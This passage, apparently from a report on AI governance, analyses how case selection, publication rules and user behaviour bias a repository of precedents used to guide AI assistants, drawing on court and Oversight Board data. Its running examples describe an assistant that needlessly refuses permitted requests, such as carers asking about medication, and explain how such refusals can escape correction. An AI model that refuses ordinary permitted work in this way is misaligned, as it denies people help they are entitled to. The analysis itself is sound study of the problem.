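The effect on a real court would probably be smaller, because judges write opinions that explain the rule and lower courts read them. Narechania found that new justices change the docket, but this finding does not show how much of any later change in the law came from the docket rather than from new votes on the outcome.

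### What an outsider learns from the chosen cases

Anyone who reads only a court's chosen cases may misunderstand the rule behind them. To measure this problem, Kastellec and Lax simulated cases under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the police. They set the rule themselves, so they knew what it was.

They started with a random sample of real appeals court decisions from 1960 to 1990 and copied it ten times to make a pool of 12,610 cases. Each case was a list of facts, such as whether the police had searched a home and whether they had a warrant. Every fact had a weight, which Kastellec and Lax took, with small changes, from an earlier analysis of Supreme Court decisions. Adding the weights of the facts present to a starting value of 1.97 gives a total, z, and the chance that the Court upholds the search is

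1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Searching a home has a weight of −2.77. With no other relevant facts, z is −0.80 and the Court upholds the search 31 per cent of the time. A warrant adds 1.73 to z, which raises the chance to 72 per cent. The simulation then used each case's probability to draw its outcome at random. About three-quarters of the searches in the pool were upheld.

Next, Kastellec and Lax simulated a researcher who sees only the Court's docket. They drew 300 cases, 180 at random and 120 according to a strategy for choosing cases. They estimated the weights from these cases and used the estimates to predict the outcomes of all the remaining cases. They repeated this 1,000 times for each strategy.

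"Close" cases had a 45 to 55 per cent chance of going either way. In "anomalous" cases, the Court had ruled against what the facts suggested, for example by rejecting a search that looked almost certainly lawful.

| How the 120 cases were chosen | Other cases predicted wrongly | Error in the share of searches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 19% | None |
| Close cases | 18% | 11 points too high |
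| Anomalous cases | 30% | About 10 points too high |
| Anomalous cases in which the Court rejected the search | 53% | 30 points too high |

The researcher learned the rule about as well from close cases as from random ones. An error rate of 18 or 19 per cent is near the best possible here, because the outcomes were partly random. But as with the homework assistant, close cases did not show how common each answer was. The researcher would have concluded from them that the Court rejected about 36 per cent of searches, when the true figure was about 25.

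Anomalous cases did far more harm. In the full pool, searching a home lowered the chance that the Court would uphold the search by about 40 percentage points. A researcher who saw only the anomalous docket would typically have concluded that it raised the chance by 3.5 points. Simply guessing that the Court upheld every search would have been wrong only 25 per cent of the time, less often than predictions from either anomalous docket. The usual statistical warning signs would not have helped. For the effect of a warrant, the dockets with the most misleading estimates also had the smallest standard errors, so the worst estimates looked the most reliable.

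A deciding body for AI could easily end up with a docket of unusual cases, because surprising cases are interesting. For example, a man might ask an assistant for train times to a small town, and the assistant might refuse because he said earlier that his former partner had moved there to get away from him. The body would be right to uphold the refusal. But if the record includes the request and leaves out the earlier remark, a model will learn that train times are dangerous. The precedent therefore has to state any unusual fact that the decision depends on.

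The simulations probably understate the danger, because 60 per cent of every docket was random. But they give the researcher only facts and outcomes. A language model can also read the reasons for a decision, and good reasons would show it which facts made the difference.

Kastellec and Lax also show how a selected docket can mislead an audit. Klein and Hume had used the Supreme Court's decisions to predict how it would want appeals courts to rule, and found that those courts departed from the prediction in 21 per cent of cases. Kastellec and Lax found that 42 per cent of this apparent disobedience made no political sense, because liberal judges seemed to have defied the Supreme Court to reach conservative results, or conservative judges to reach liberal ones.

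A flawed measure of obedience is a more plausible explanation. In the simulations, even perfectly obedient lower courts would have appeared to disobey in at least 18 per cent of cases. An auditor who infers a deciding body's rule from its published cases and then grades an assistant against that rule could make the same mistake, blaming the assistant for apparent errors that come from how the body selected its cases.

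### Meta's Oversight Board

The closest existing comparison to an AI deciding body is the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta set it up and pays for it through a trust, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. The board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals, compared with one grant for every 59 petitions at the Supreme Court.

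Staff sort through the appeals, and a committee of Board members chooses the cases. The committee looks for disputes that affect many people or raise important questions about Meta's policies. When the Board shows interest in a case, Meta looks at the post again and sometimes admits that it made a mistake. The Board can then publish a short "summary decision" instead of holding a full review. Of the 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, 32 were standard and two were expedited.

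As described earlier, a company can correct its mistakes without leaving any trace in the record. The summary decisions partly solve this problem by making the company's concession public, but the Board still sees only the mistakes in cases it was already considering.

Some regions produce more appeals than others. The last column shows how many of the 65 decisions each region would have had if its share of decisions had matched its share of appeals.

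| Region chosen by the user | Share of appeals in 2024 | Proportional share of 65 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 33% | 21 |
| Europe | 25% | 16 |
| Asia Pacific and Oceania | 14% | 9 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 12% | 8 |
| Central and South Asia | 7% | 5 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 6% | 4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3% | 2 |

Taking cases in proportion to each region's appeals would not make the record representative, because most of Meta's users live outside the regions that send most of the appeals. The Board might do better by taking more cases from places where few people appeal. Its annual report doesn't break down decisions by region, so an auditor would have to read and classify all 65 to find out whether the Board does this.

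The same is true of policies. Bullying and harassment accounted for the largest share of users' appeals to restore a post (22.3 per cent), followed by nudity and sexual activity (17.7), violence and incitement (17.4), hateful conduct (16.2) and restricted goods (7.4). The Board's examples of its work that year are Holocaust denial, intimate images shared without consent, illegal voting, child marriage, political speech and homophobic violence. The Board acknowledges that the many national elections held in 2024 influenced its choice of cases on voter fraud, misinformation and political satire.

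These are serious subjects, and few people would want the Board to spend a fifth of its time on insults. But a model trained on its decisions would learn from many political cases and perhaps very few of the quarrels that take up much of a moderator's day.

Meta can also refer cases to the Board, and it referred eight in 2024. The Board may decline a referral. If it had decided all eight, they would have made up 12 per cent of its decisions, although they were only about one in 70,000 of the cases submitted. Meta also decides when to ask for a "policy advisory opinion", in which the Board answers a general question instead of ruling on a post.

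How the company frames a question matters too. In the second half of 2025, the Board accepted a request about Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the Board will advise on what the company should consider when it introduces the feature outside the United States. That question is narrower than whether Community Notes are a good idea.

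In late 2025, after about five years of hearing cases, the Oversight Board agreed for the first time to review how Meta disables accounts. Suspended accounts are the largest category of dispute at Appeals Centre Europe, so a deciding body's remit can exclude a common kind of dispute.

### Who would choose the docket of an AI Court?

In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) proposes a public institution that would do similar work for AI. Citizens would help to draft and ratify a constitution for AI, and developers of the most capable models would have to train them on it. An "AI Court" would decide claims that a system had violated the constitution and keep its rulings in a public repository for training later models. One of Abiri's examples is a lending system that turns down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with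 similar finances. Training on a ruling against that system would teach future models to avoid the same pattern.

Abiri criticises the Oversight Board because its authority comes from a company rather than a political community. The AI Court would avoid that objection because it would apply rules the public had adopted, but the problem of selection would remain. Abiri says the court would select the cases it reviews, and he expects technology companies, civil society groups, citizens and social movements to bring most of them. His proposal is a sketch, and he does not say how the court should choose among the cases it receives.

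Giving one institution control of both the docket and the repository would also compound its preferences. Suppose the court is twice as likely to accept disputes about discrimination as disputes about needless refusals, and twice as likely to record the rulings as precedents. Neither preference is unreasonable or looks large to the people who hold it, but together they would make a discrimination dispute four times as likely as a needless-refusal dispute to end up in the repository, all else being equal.

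Abiri's main safeguard is public argument. A model could cite the precedents it relied on, and people who disagreed could object that a precedent was wrongly decided or did not fit the new case. This is an advantage over a system that gives no reasons. Public argument works less well against a selection effect, because nobody can cite the missing precedents that would have corrected the model.

If the judges choose the cases, a single appointment could shift the court as it did in the nine-member example. Developers who choose the cases can keep awkward questions away from the court. A separate screening panel, or a lottery for part of the docket, would weaken both groups' control over selection. The public in Abiri's proposal would already be ratifying a constitution, so it could also ratify the rule for choosing cases.

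### The public can judge only what it is shown

The choice of cases matters just as much when members of the public make the decisions. In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey, more than 1,000 people around the world ranked alternative answers to prompts, and the company compared their preferences with its Model Spec. OpenAI supplied prompts about questions on which people's values differ, and its models supplied the answers. This was a sensible use of volunteers' time, since people rarely disagree about routine requests such as converting miles to kilometres. However, a different set of prompts could have produced a different level of agreement between the public and the Model Spec.

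The running example shows how large the difference can be. The assistant refuses every prompt scoring 50 or more, while the public would refuse only those scoring 60 or more. If a survey used only prompts scoring below 50 or above 60, the public would always agree with the assistant. If all the prompts scored between 50 and 59, the public would never agree. With prompts spread evenly over the scale, agreement would be 90 per cent. The three surveys could produce these different results even if their participants were perfectly representative and answered with great care.

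A company that wanted reassuring results could exploit this, but an oversight is more likely, because the people who write the prompts include the controversies they already know about. If nobody at the company has noticed that the assistant is too cautious with, say, carers who ask about medication, the survey will not include a prompt about it and the public will have no chance to object.

### The case for letting the body choose

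A strong argument for discretion is that careful judgment is scarce. Suppose a panel of the public can decide 65 disputes a year, as many as the Oversight Board decided in 2024. If it drew them at random from the running example, only about 13 would score between 50 and 70, and the panel would spend four-fifths of its time confirming answers that hardly anyone disputes. If it looked for close cases instead, it could place the line much more precisely with the same effort.

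One well-chosen question can also settle very many disputes. The Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", once led to more removals under Meta's rules than any other word, because Meta treated it as praise when people applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. In 2024 the Oversight Board advised Meta to allow the word in posts that showed no signs of violence and did not otherwise praise such people, and Meta changed its policy. Deciding appeals about the word one at a time would have taken the Board far longer, and each ruling would have helped only one user.

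Just as the Supreme Court prefers cases on which lower courts conflict, a deciding body could look for cases in which two assistants that are supposed to follow the same principle treat the same request differently. At least one of them is departing from the public's reading of the principle, and a ruling would show which. The body would then have a reason for taking cases that does not depend on its members' politics or the news. Disagreement cannot be the only reason, because the body would miss questions on which every assistant makes the same mistake.

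The defence is weaker when "important" means whatever the people choosing happen to find important. Narechania would leave the Supreme Court its discretion, but he argues that the justices should explain their grants more fully and treat those explanations as a kind of precedent, so that litigants know what to expect and Congress can judge whether the system needs reform. For a repository, explaining the refusals is at least as important. If the body recorded in a few words the type of each declined dispute and the reason for declining it, an auditor could estimate a(x) for every type, including those the body has never agreed to hear.

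## Which decisions are written down as precedent

A ruling can guide people only if someone records it as a precedent. The chance that a ruling is recorded is w(x), the last factor in the formula for s(x).

American appeals courts decide thousands of times a year whether an opinion will be binding precedent. *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the Fourth Circuit, one of the twelve regional appeals courts. In 2016 the court wrote a 34-page opinion in *Doe v. Kidd* with a new analysis of how to calculate lawyers' fees, but labelled it "unpublished", so later judges of the same court do not have to follow it.

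### Unpublished opinions

The label is misleading, because many unpublished opinions are available online. Unlike published opinions, they do not bind later panels of the same court. They can at most persuade them, and until 2006 many courts did not let lawyers cite them. In 2000 a panel of the Eighth Circuit held in *Anastasoff v. United States* that the Constitution does not allow courts to deny opinions the force of precedent in this way. The government then agreed to pay the taxpayer everything she had claimed, which left nothing to decide, so the full court vacated the ruling.

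The U.S. regional appeals courts now leave most of their decisions unpublished. In the year to September 2025, they issued 24,318 final opinions and orders, of which 85.9 per cent were unpublished, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. The share ranged from 61.9 per cent in the First Circuit to 92.2 per cent in the Ninth. U.S. Courts' *Table 2.5* gives a national figure of 68.4 per cent for 1990, though the counting method has since changed.

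Each court sets its own criteria for publishing opinions. The Fourth Circuit publishes an opinion only if it meets at least one of several tests, such as clarifying a rule of law or resolving a conflict between panels. The Sixth Circuit also asks its judges to consider whether they are reversing the lower court and whether anyone has dissented. The Eighth Circuit leaves the decision to its judges.

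The written criteria only partly explain which decisions courts publish as precedent. The D.C. and Ninth Circuits have similar criteria, but from 2008 to 2018 the D.C. Circuit published 49 per cent of its decisions and the Ninth Circuit published 10 per cent. Court staff often sort the cases before a judge sees them. In the Second Circuit, staff attorneys draft an unpublished order for every civil appeal by a person without a lawyer, and the panel has to depart from that draft to set a precedent.

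### How published cases differ from the rest

The classic comparison concerns trial courts. For *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, Siegelman and Donohue (1990) listed the 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed in Chicago's federal court between mid-1972 and the end of 1986. Only 867, about 20 per cent, had an opinion on LEXIS, a legal database. Siegelman and Donohue then read the court files for a random sample of 114 cases with an opinion and 105 without.

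| | No opinion on LEXIS | Opinion on LEXIS |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 68% | 35% |
| Certified as a class action | 1.9% | 13.1% |
| Included a claim under the age discrimination act | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Average award per plaintiff | $12,375 | $47,907 |
| Won by the plaintiff, where either side won | 3.3% | 12.9% |

The difference in plaintiffs' success could be due to chance, since only ten plaintiffs won in the two samples together. The other differences are large and fit the idea that judges write about complex cases, new areas of law and high stakes. But the comparison does not isolate the choice to publish. A case that settles early gives a judge little to write about, so some of the gap comes from differences in u(x), the probability that a dispute stays unresolved.

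Readers who forget this selection draw the wrong conclusions. The sociologist Paul Burstein inferred from appeals decisions that women often act collectively against discrimination and win more than half of their cases. In a national sample of filed cases, Siegelman and Donohue found that only 16 per cent of sex discrimination suits had more than one plaintiff. Plaintiffs' overall win rate in employment discrimination cases was closer to 20 per cent than to 50.

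Brown and colleagues come closer to measuring w(x) by itself, because they counted only appeals that a court had decided. Their data cover more than 400,000 appeals from 2008 to 2018. Courts published 46 per cent of reversals but only 16 per cent of affirmances. Among all decisions, affirmances outnumbered full and partial reversals by more than four to one, but among published decisions the ratio was only about three to two.

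Appellants without a lawyer got a published opinion 2.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.2 per cent for all appellants. The rate was 6.3 per cent for immigration appeals and 59 per cent for environmental cases. Brown and colleagues did not control for differences between the cases and make no causal claim about these gaps. Many appeals by prisoners and immigrants may raise no new question. These appeals are also so numerous that even a low rate can produce a fair number of precedents.

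A preference for recording reversals would distort an AI precedent repository in a predictable direction. Suppose, as before, that the assistant refuses everything from 50 upwards and the public's line is at 60. The deciding body then reverses the refusals between 50 and 59 and affirms those from 60 upwards. If it records most of the reversals and few of the affirmances, the highest allowed request on record might be at 58 and the lowest refusal at 90. A nearest-neighbour reader would put the line halfway between them, at 74, and an assistant that had been too cautious would become too permissive.

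### Judges who choose what will bind others

Judges may also use publication to shape the law. *Strategic Judicial Lawmaking* (Law, 2004) examined every asylum case that the Ninth Circuit decided over ten years and estimated whether each judge was more likely to vote for asylum in published cases. The study found this pattern for a number of judges appointed by Democratic presidents, but not among Republican appointees.

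This result could arise because judges vote more ideologically when the ruling will bind later panels, or because they vote the same way in every case and ask for publication when they win. In the Ninth Circuit, a single panel member can have an opinion published, so a judge wouldn't need colleagues' support for publication. The general preference for publishing reversals may also contribute, because a vote for asylum is usually a vote to overturn the government's decision, but it would be odd if that affected only one party's appointees. Whatever the cause, someone who read only the published cases would overestimate how often these judges favour asylum.

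Some unpublished cases are also difficult. *Stalking Secret Law* (Merritt and Brudney, 2001), a study of appeals from a federal agency's decisions, found substantial partisan disagreement in the unpublished opinions. It also found that publication depended partly on how many of the judges had attended elite law schools, which no court lists as a criterion for publication.

The legal scholar Judith Resnik suggests that some judges join a ruling on condition that it stays unpublished. Only about 1 per cent of the unpublished opinions that Brown and colleagues sampled had a dissent. This is consistent with such bargains but is weak evidence for them, because several courts treat a dissent as a reason to publish. Members of a panel deciding AI disputes could easily make similar bargains, compromising on a hard case and agreeing not to make it a precedent. The repository would then lack a ruling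 on a borderline case.

The parties can sometimes influence which decisions become precedent too. In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded the Eleventh Circuit to publish an opinion in the commission's favour. The law professor Lauren Robel warned that frequent litigants can use such requests to "stack the precedential deck". An AI developer that could have its wins recorded would gain the same advantage over users.

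### The case for leaving decisions out

Judges have practical reasons for not publishing every opinion. Judge Boyce Martin of the Sixth Circuit argued that publishing too many needless opinions would make the law harder to understand. The legal scholar Marin Levy points out that judges have limited attention, and that a court can correct more errors and develop the law better if it spends less time on repetitive or frivolous appeals. Judge Diane Sykes of the Seventh Circuit adds that unpublished opinions are often short and tied to particular facts, so they can mislead people who rely on them later.

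These arguments also apply to a repository. Once the record contains a refusal at 62, another at 90 doesn't help locate the line. Software can store millions of such rulings, but a search that returns only a few cases may show five copies of the same routine refusal and miss a more useful case. A ruling that a tired panel made in two minutes, without writing down its reasons, may be right for the person who complained but a poor guide to other cases.

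Routine rulings are hard to recognise when they are being made. William Reynolds and William Richman found many unpublished opinions that made new law, and concluded that judges cannot reliably tell, when writing an opinion, whether it does so. Small cases can also matter in large numbers. If a deciding body handles 40 complaints from farmers about refusals to discuss pesticides, and omits each ruling from the repository as a one-off, the next farmer's complaint will look like a one-off too. A simple log of the omitted rulings would reveal the pattern without adding 40 precedents.

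### Dropping the cases that divide raters

An operator might record only the cases on which raters largely agreed, since a clear answer seems a better guide than a contested one, but this would leave the hard cases out of the repository.

If raters divide on every request between 45 and 75 in the running example and the operator drops them all, the nearest surviving cases are an allowed request at 45 and a refused one at 75. A nearest-neighbour reader then puts the line at 60, which is correct only because the gap extends equally far on both sides of the public's line. If the gap instead runs from 30 to 65, the reader puts the line at 47.5, and the assistant wrongly refuses 12.5 of every hundred requests, even though every decision left in the record is right.

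A lopsided gap could easily arise if, for example, a fifth of the raters are very cautious and would refuse everything from 30 upwards, while the others all want a line within a few points of 60. If the operator requires 90 per cent agreement, the cautious raters' votes are enough to remove nearly every request between 30 and 60. Above 60 they agree with almost everyone else, so the gap soon ends. The cautious raters are outvoted on every request between 30 and the mid-50s, yet they move the assistant's line towards their own.

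With small panels, the filter also lets some hard cases through by chance. Suppose five people rate each case and the operator keeps those with at most one dissenter. About 42 per cent of the requests that the public would allow by 60 to 40 would pass the filter, and the panel would refuse a fifth of those. Recording every such case by simple majority would be worse, because 32 per cent would be wrong. But the filter's remaining mistakes have four or five votes out of five behind them, so they look like settled cases, and nothing in the votes would alert a model or an auditor to the error.

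### Which facts the summary keeps

A precedent is usually a summary of what happened, and readers can't use a fact the summary leaves out to distinguish a later case. For example, a man asks an assistant how to get past the passcode on a phone. He explains that it belonged to his late father and that he is the estate's executor. The deciding body rules that the assistant should help, and someone records the case as "user asks how to unlock a phone without the passcode: allow". Later, another user asks how to unlock his girlfriend's phone. A reader following Chen and Zhang's procedure might not set this precedent aside, because the summary doesn't mention that the first phone's owner was dead.

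More cases of the same kind would not help. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who ask this question have a right to open the phone, and the public would help them and refuse the other 30. A rule that ignores who owns the phone has to treat all 100 alike, so it is wrong at least 30 times, however many precedents it draws on. A capable model that also has the written principle would probably refuse the boyfriend anyway. The model is more likely to go wrong when the importance of the missing fact is hard to guess.

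American courts partly avoid this problem because they seldom give their briefest decisions the force of precedent. In recent years unpublished opinions have averaged about 1,000 words, roughly a fifth of the length of published ones, and the Fourth Circuit's rules allow them to omit some of the facts. A repository that turned every ruling into a two-line precedent would give that force to far shorter texts. The person who writes the summary cannot foresee which facts will matter in later disputes, so the operator should keep the original request with the summary, after removing personal details.

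### Adding synthetic variations

An operator can also add cases that nobody has brought. In the University of Washington design, a language model rewrites a seed case by changing one of the facts that the legal experts named. If the model wrote three versions of each of the 33 seed cases for each of the 28 facts, it would add 2,772 cases, and the seed cases would make up about 1 per cent of the record.

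The 84 variations would differ in data practices, locations and ages of users, but all would involve a mobile-game company. A fact that no expert named, such as whether the person asking can afford a lawyer, would vary only by accident. In the design by Feng and colleagues, crowd workers edit the cases and could add some missing facts, but a worker who sees a few cases at a time would find it hard to notice what is missing from thousands.

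Variations also give some disputes more weight than others. Chen and Zhang's search returned up to 15 cases, and for a question about a game company's data, all 15 could be versions of one seed case. The apparent agreement among precedents would then come from a single dispute that people had judged 15 times. Variations can shift the balance of answers too. If the experts named ten relevant facts for a refused seed case and two for an allowed one, three versions per fact would give 30 variations of the refused case and six of the allowed one. Unless the changes often reversed the answer, a model that learns from these proportions would treat refusal as normal.

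Synthetic variations are still a cheap way to fill a gap around the line. If a request at 30 was allowed and one at 65 was refused, the operator could have a model write versions in between and ask the public about them. Correct rulings at 58 and 62 would put the line back at 60. But raters are likely to disagree about those two versions, so an operator who drops divided cases would pay for them and then discard them.

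## Whether later cases correct an unrepresentative record

Later cases may correct a record that starts out unrepresentative. If an assistant refuses requests that the public would allow, some of the people it turns away may complain, and a ruling in their favour adds an allowed case that the record lacked. Economists and legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether courts correct bad rules in this way, which depends largely on who has a reason to bring the next case.

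### Why bad rules might attract more challenges

Two articles from 1977 give the optimistic answer, arguing that courts can end up with efficient rules without aiming for them. Both call a rule efficient if it minimizes the total cost to the people it affects.

Paul Rubin's *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* explains changes in the law by what the parties stand to gain. Suppose a rule costs railways $100,000 a year, while the opposite rule would cost farmers $40,000. The railways will spend more on attacking the rule than the farmers will on defending it, so they keep going to court until a judge changes it. The farmers, with less at stake, then have less reason to fight for the old rule. This process leads to efficient rules only if both sides expect to face the same issue again. If only one side does, the law tends to move in that side's favour, whether or not the result is efficient. If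 neither does, the rule tends to stay as it is.

George Priest argues in *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules* that judges get more chances to replace inefficient rules than efficient ones, even if the parties don't care about the rule itself. Inefficient rules cause larger losses, so disputes about them involve more money, and disputes with more at stake are less likely to settle.

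Good rules can prevail even if judges don't know which rules are good. Suppose a court tosses a coin to choose between a good rule and a bad one whenever a case arrives. In any year, the chance of a case is 20 per cent under the bad rule and 5 per cent under the good one. The court therefore has a 10 per cent chance each year of dropping the bad rule, but only a 2.5 per cent chance of dropping the good one. In the long run, the good rule is in force 80 per cent of the time.

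The improvement comes entirely from the difference in how often the two rules lead to cases. If the bad rule led to half as many cases as the good one, the good rule would be in force only a third of the time.

An AI precedent repository also has a different aim, which is to follow the public's reading. Rubin's and Priest's mechanisms favour rules that save money for people who might otherwise go to court, and a representative panel may not choose those rules.

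### Biased judges who bring in new facts

*The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) models how judges change the law once a case reaches them. The judges have different biases, and changing a precedent takes effort and may bring them criticism. A judge can overrule a precedent, which replaces the old rule, or distinguish it, which keeps the old rule but makes the outcome depend on an additional fact.

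In their example, a dog bites someone. The dog is either a pit bull or a golden retriever, and the victim may or may not have kicked it. The best rule makes the owner pay unless the victim kicked a golden retriever. The first case involves a golden retriever that nobody kicked, and a judge who dislikes dogs rules that owners must always pay.

Later, a golden retriever bites a man who kicked it. A judge who wants the most efficient rule would excuse owners only if their dog was a golden retriever and had been kicked. A judge who favours dogs might excuse the owner of any dog that had been kicked, including a pit bull, and this broader exception could do more harm than the original rule. If changing the law takes much effort, the first judge may not bother because the improvement is small, while the second changes it anyway because he strongly dislikes the existing rule.

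The mathematical version shows why the law can still improve on average. The dog's aggressiveness and the victim's quietness each range from 0 to 1, and all combinations are equally common. The owner should pay when the two add up to at least 1, but judges can use only simple cutoffs.

- A judge who looks only at aggressiveness does best with a cutoff of 0.5, and gets 25 per cent of cases wrong.
- A second judge can add cutoffs for quietness. Owners of the calmer dogs pay if the victim's quietness is at least 0.75, and owners of the more aggressive dogs pay if it is at least 0.25. The error rate falls to 12.5 per cent.
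- If the second judge favours dog owners and sets both of the new cutoffs 0.125 too high, the error rate is about 16 per cent, which is still an improvement.
- If the second judge sets the new cutoffs so high that owners never pay, half of all cases come out wrong.

A moderately biased judge can improve the law by distinguishing a precedent, because doing so brings in a relevant fact that the earlier rule left out. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that distinguishing is beneficial on average if judges can change the law without too much effort, although the law becomes fully efficient only under implausibly strict conditions. Overruling brings in no new facts, and the law may swing between extremes as one biased judge replaces another's rule.

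A repository grows mostly by distinguishing new cases from earlier ones, since each new precedent can record a combination of facts that earlier ones lacked. This helps only if the case summary mentions the new fact. The effort needed to reopen a question also matters, because if panel members have to write a long justification, those with the strongest views are the most likely to do it.

The model also assumes that the mix of disputes stays the same whatever the rule is. That assumption is reasonable for dogs, because they do not know the law, but much less reasonable for people who use an AI assistant.

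### How a rule can keep away the cases that would correct it

Gillian Hadfield's *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992) observes that people adapt to the rule in force. Some comply with it and others give up the activity, so courts see only the disputes that arise from what people still do. As a result, even judges who want the best possible rule learn about a rule's effects from a biased sample.

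An assistant's users can adapt in the same way. In the running example, suppose the repository has an allowed case at 38 and a refused case at 62. A nearest-neighbour reader puts the line at 50, while the public's line is at 60. People make 10,000 requests a month, so the assistant needlessly refuses 1,000 of them. One in 100 of these refusals leads to a complaint, and the deciding body rules on one complaint in 50. A single ruling that allows a request at 55 would move the line to 58.5 and remove most of the error.

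If people keep making these requests, they will complain about 120 times in a year, and there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one complaint gets a ruling. But if users learn to expect a refusal, and the number of requests between 50 and 59 halves every month, there will be only about 20 complaints in total, however long the assistant runs. The chance that none of them gets a ruling is about two in three.

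| | Requests continue | Requests halve each month |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals in the first month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Needless refusals in the seventh month | 1,000 | 16 |
| Complaints about them in the first year | 120 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one ruling in the first year | 91% | 33% |

The assistant would also appear to be improving, even though its line had not moved. If the 4,000 monthly requests at 60 or above continue, needless refusals fall from 20 per cent of all refusals to 0.4 per cent within seven months. An auditor who sampled the refusals would then find almost nothing wrong.

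This reverses the assumption behind Priest's argument, because the bad rule now leads to fewer cases. The example depends on how quickly people give up, and they may give up slowly if the request matters to them or if they can't get help elsewhere. When the AI mistakenly gives help it should have refused, users have no reason to stop asking, but such mistakes rarely lead to complaints either.

A rule can also prevent its own correction after a dispute has arisen. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), builds on the Priest-Klein model, in which disputes with a predictable outcome tend to settle. Once a court has made a mistaken rule, people on the wrong side of it can often predict that they will lose, so they settle or give up, and the court doesn't get the case it would need to reconsider the rule. Schauer expects some correction from unclear cases at the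 edges of the rule and from repeat players willing to litigate a clear one, but he thinks it will usually lag behind the mistakes.

The rules a court makes when deciding some people's disputes may also bind people whose disputes never reach a court. Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, gives the example of the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. For decades, most Fourth Amendment cases have come from defendants trying to keep incriminating evidence out of their trials, and judges are reluctant to let criminals go free. In some early cases, a defendant had confided in an undercover informant, and the courts held that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily share. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to everyone's bank records and the phone numbers they dial.

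Something similar could happen to carers who ask an assistant about doses of medicine. If they stop asking after a few refusals, the remaining disputes about doses may come mostly from people who want to misuse the drugs. The deciding body could rule correctly on every dispute and still leave a record that makes the assistant refuse carers.

### Why a single vivid case seems typical

Even when a useful case arrives, the people who decide it may draw too general a lesson from it. Judges often state a rule for later disputes while settling the current one. Schauer argues that the case in front of them then seems more typical than it is. He relies on psychological research into the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Having to decide the case, rather than just hear about it, may narrow a judge's attention further.

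Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama city commissioner had sued the newspaper over an advertisement by supporters of the civil rights movement. The advertisement's factual errors were mostly trivial, but a jury awarded the commissioner $500,000. The Supreme Court ruled that public officials can win a libel case only if the publisher knew that a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Schauer thinks the same justices would have chosen a different rule if the case before them had not been an attempt to punish the civil rights movement, though he does not claim that the rule they chose is wrong.

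Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *The Trouble with Cases*, stress that the problem can arise even when a case is decided correctly. The Court could be right to protect the newspaper and still write a poor rule for more ordinary disputes, such as when a newspaper accuses a local official of financial misconduct. They also argue that unusual cases are more likely than ordinary ones to get past each stage, from the first complaint to a published opinion. A tobacco company might settle two dozen lawsuits, accept defeat in another dozen, and appeal only the one in which the smoker had ignored especially clear warnings.

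Publicity can have a similar effect without any general rule. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that restaurants across the United States began to serve cooler coffee after a jury found against McDonald's over a coffee burn. Few restaurant owners would have heard about the lawsuits that failed, and billions of hot drinks injure nobody. An AI developer might react the same way to a famous ruling against its assistant, by making the assistant refuse many requests that only resemble the one in the ruling.

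Courts may also change good rules too readily. Schauer points out that a rule can be right 99 per cent of the time and look bad to a court that hears only about the other 1 per cent. Similarly, a repository's deciding body may overreact to mistakes that produce many complaints and fail to correct those that make people stop asking.

The court cases in these two articles are illustrations, and Schauer admits that they may be unrepresentative. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon, which Rachlinski describes in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006). People had to decide whether a man was liable for allegedly defamatory posts on an internet message board. Part of the question was whether message boards are like newspapers, which had more protection from libel suits. Those who read good things about the man's character tended to decide in his favour and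 also became more likely to think that a message board is like a newspaper, so their view of one person had changed their answer to a general question. The participants were not judges, who might be better at keeping their view of a person from affecting how they answer a general question.

A repository that stores only facts and decisions avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to write a general rule. The problem returns when a panel adds its reasons, or when the developer rewrites the principle after a memorable ruling.

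### Whether looking at more cases helps

The legal scholar Emily Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), accepts most of Schauer's argument but thinks traditional legal practice limits the damage. Before judges decide a case, they search earlier decisions for a rule that applies. If the rule gives a bad result in the new case, they will usually have found at least one situation in which it worked well, which makes them less likely to discard it. If no rule applies, they look for similar cases. Sherwin thinks this search is useful even when the comparison proves little, because judges see a wider range of facts.

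She also expects comparisons to keep new rules narrow. In her example, a court must decide who owns a cave that lies under one person's land but has its entrance on another's. Earlier cases gave minerals to the owner of the land above them. The court can extend that rule to caves without announcing a theory of property, so a mistake would affect fewer people.

Sherwin offers no data, but one experiment that Rachlinski describes supports the idea that comparison changes judgments. Cass Sunstein and colleagues asked people to set punitive damages for an outrageous fraud and for a serious injury caused by a dangerous product. People who saw only one case set higher damages for the fraud than for the injury. Those who saw both set higher damages for the injury, apparently because comparing the cases reminded them that physical harm is worse.

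Readers of a repository have a similar opportunity when they retrieve several precedents for each new request. But a search can return only recorded cases. If carers have stopped asking about medicine, the five most similar cases may all involve people who wanted to misuse it, and reading all five could make the reader more confident in the wrong rule. Comparison can also mislead. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, a borderline refund request looked weaker next to precedents that clearly qualified. Sherwin concedes that following precedent and reasoning from similar cases both carry past errors forward, and she calls them only partial correctives.

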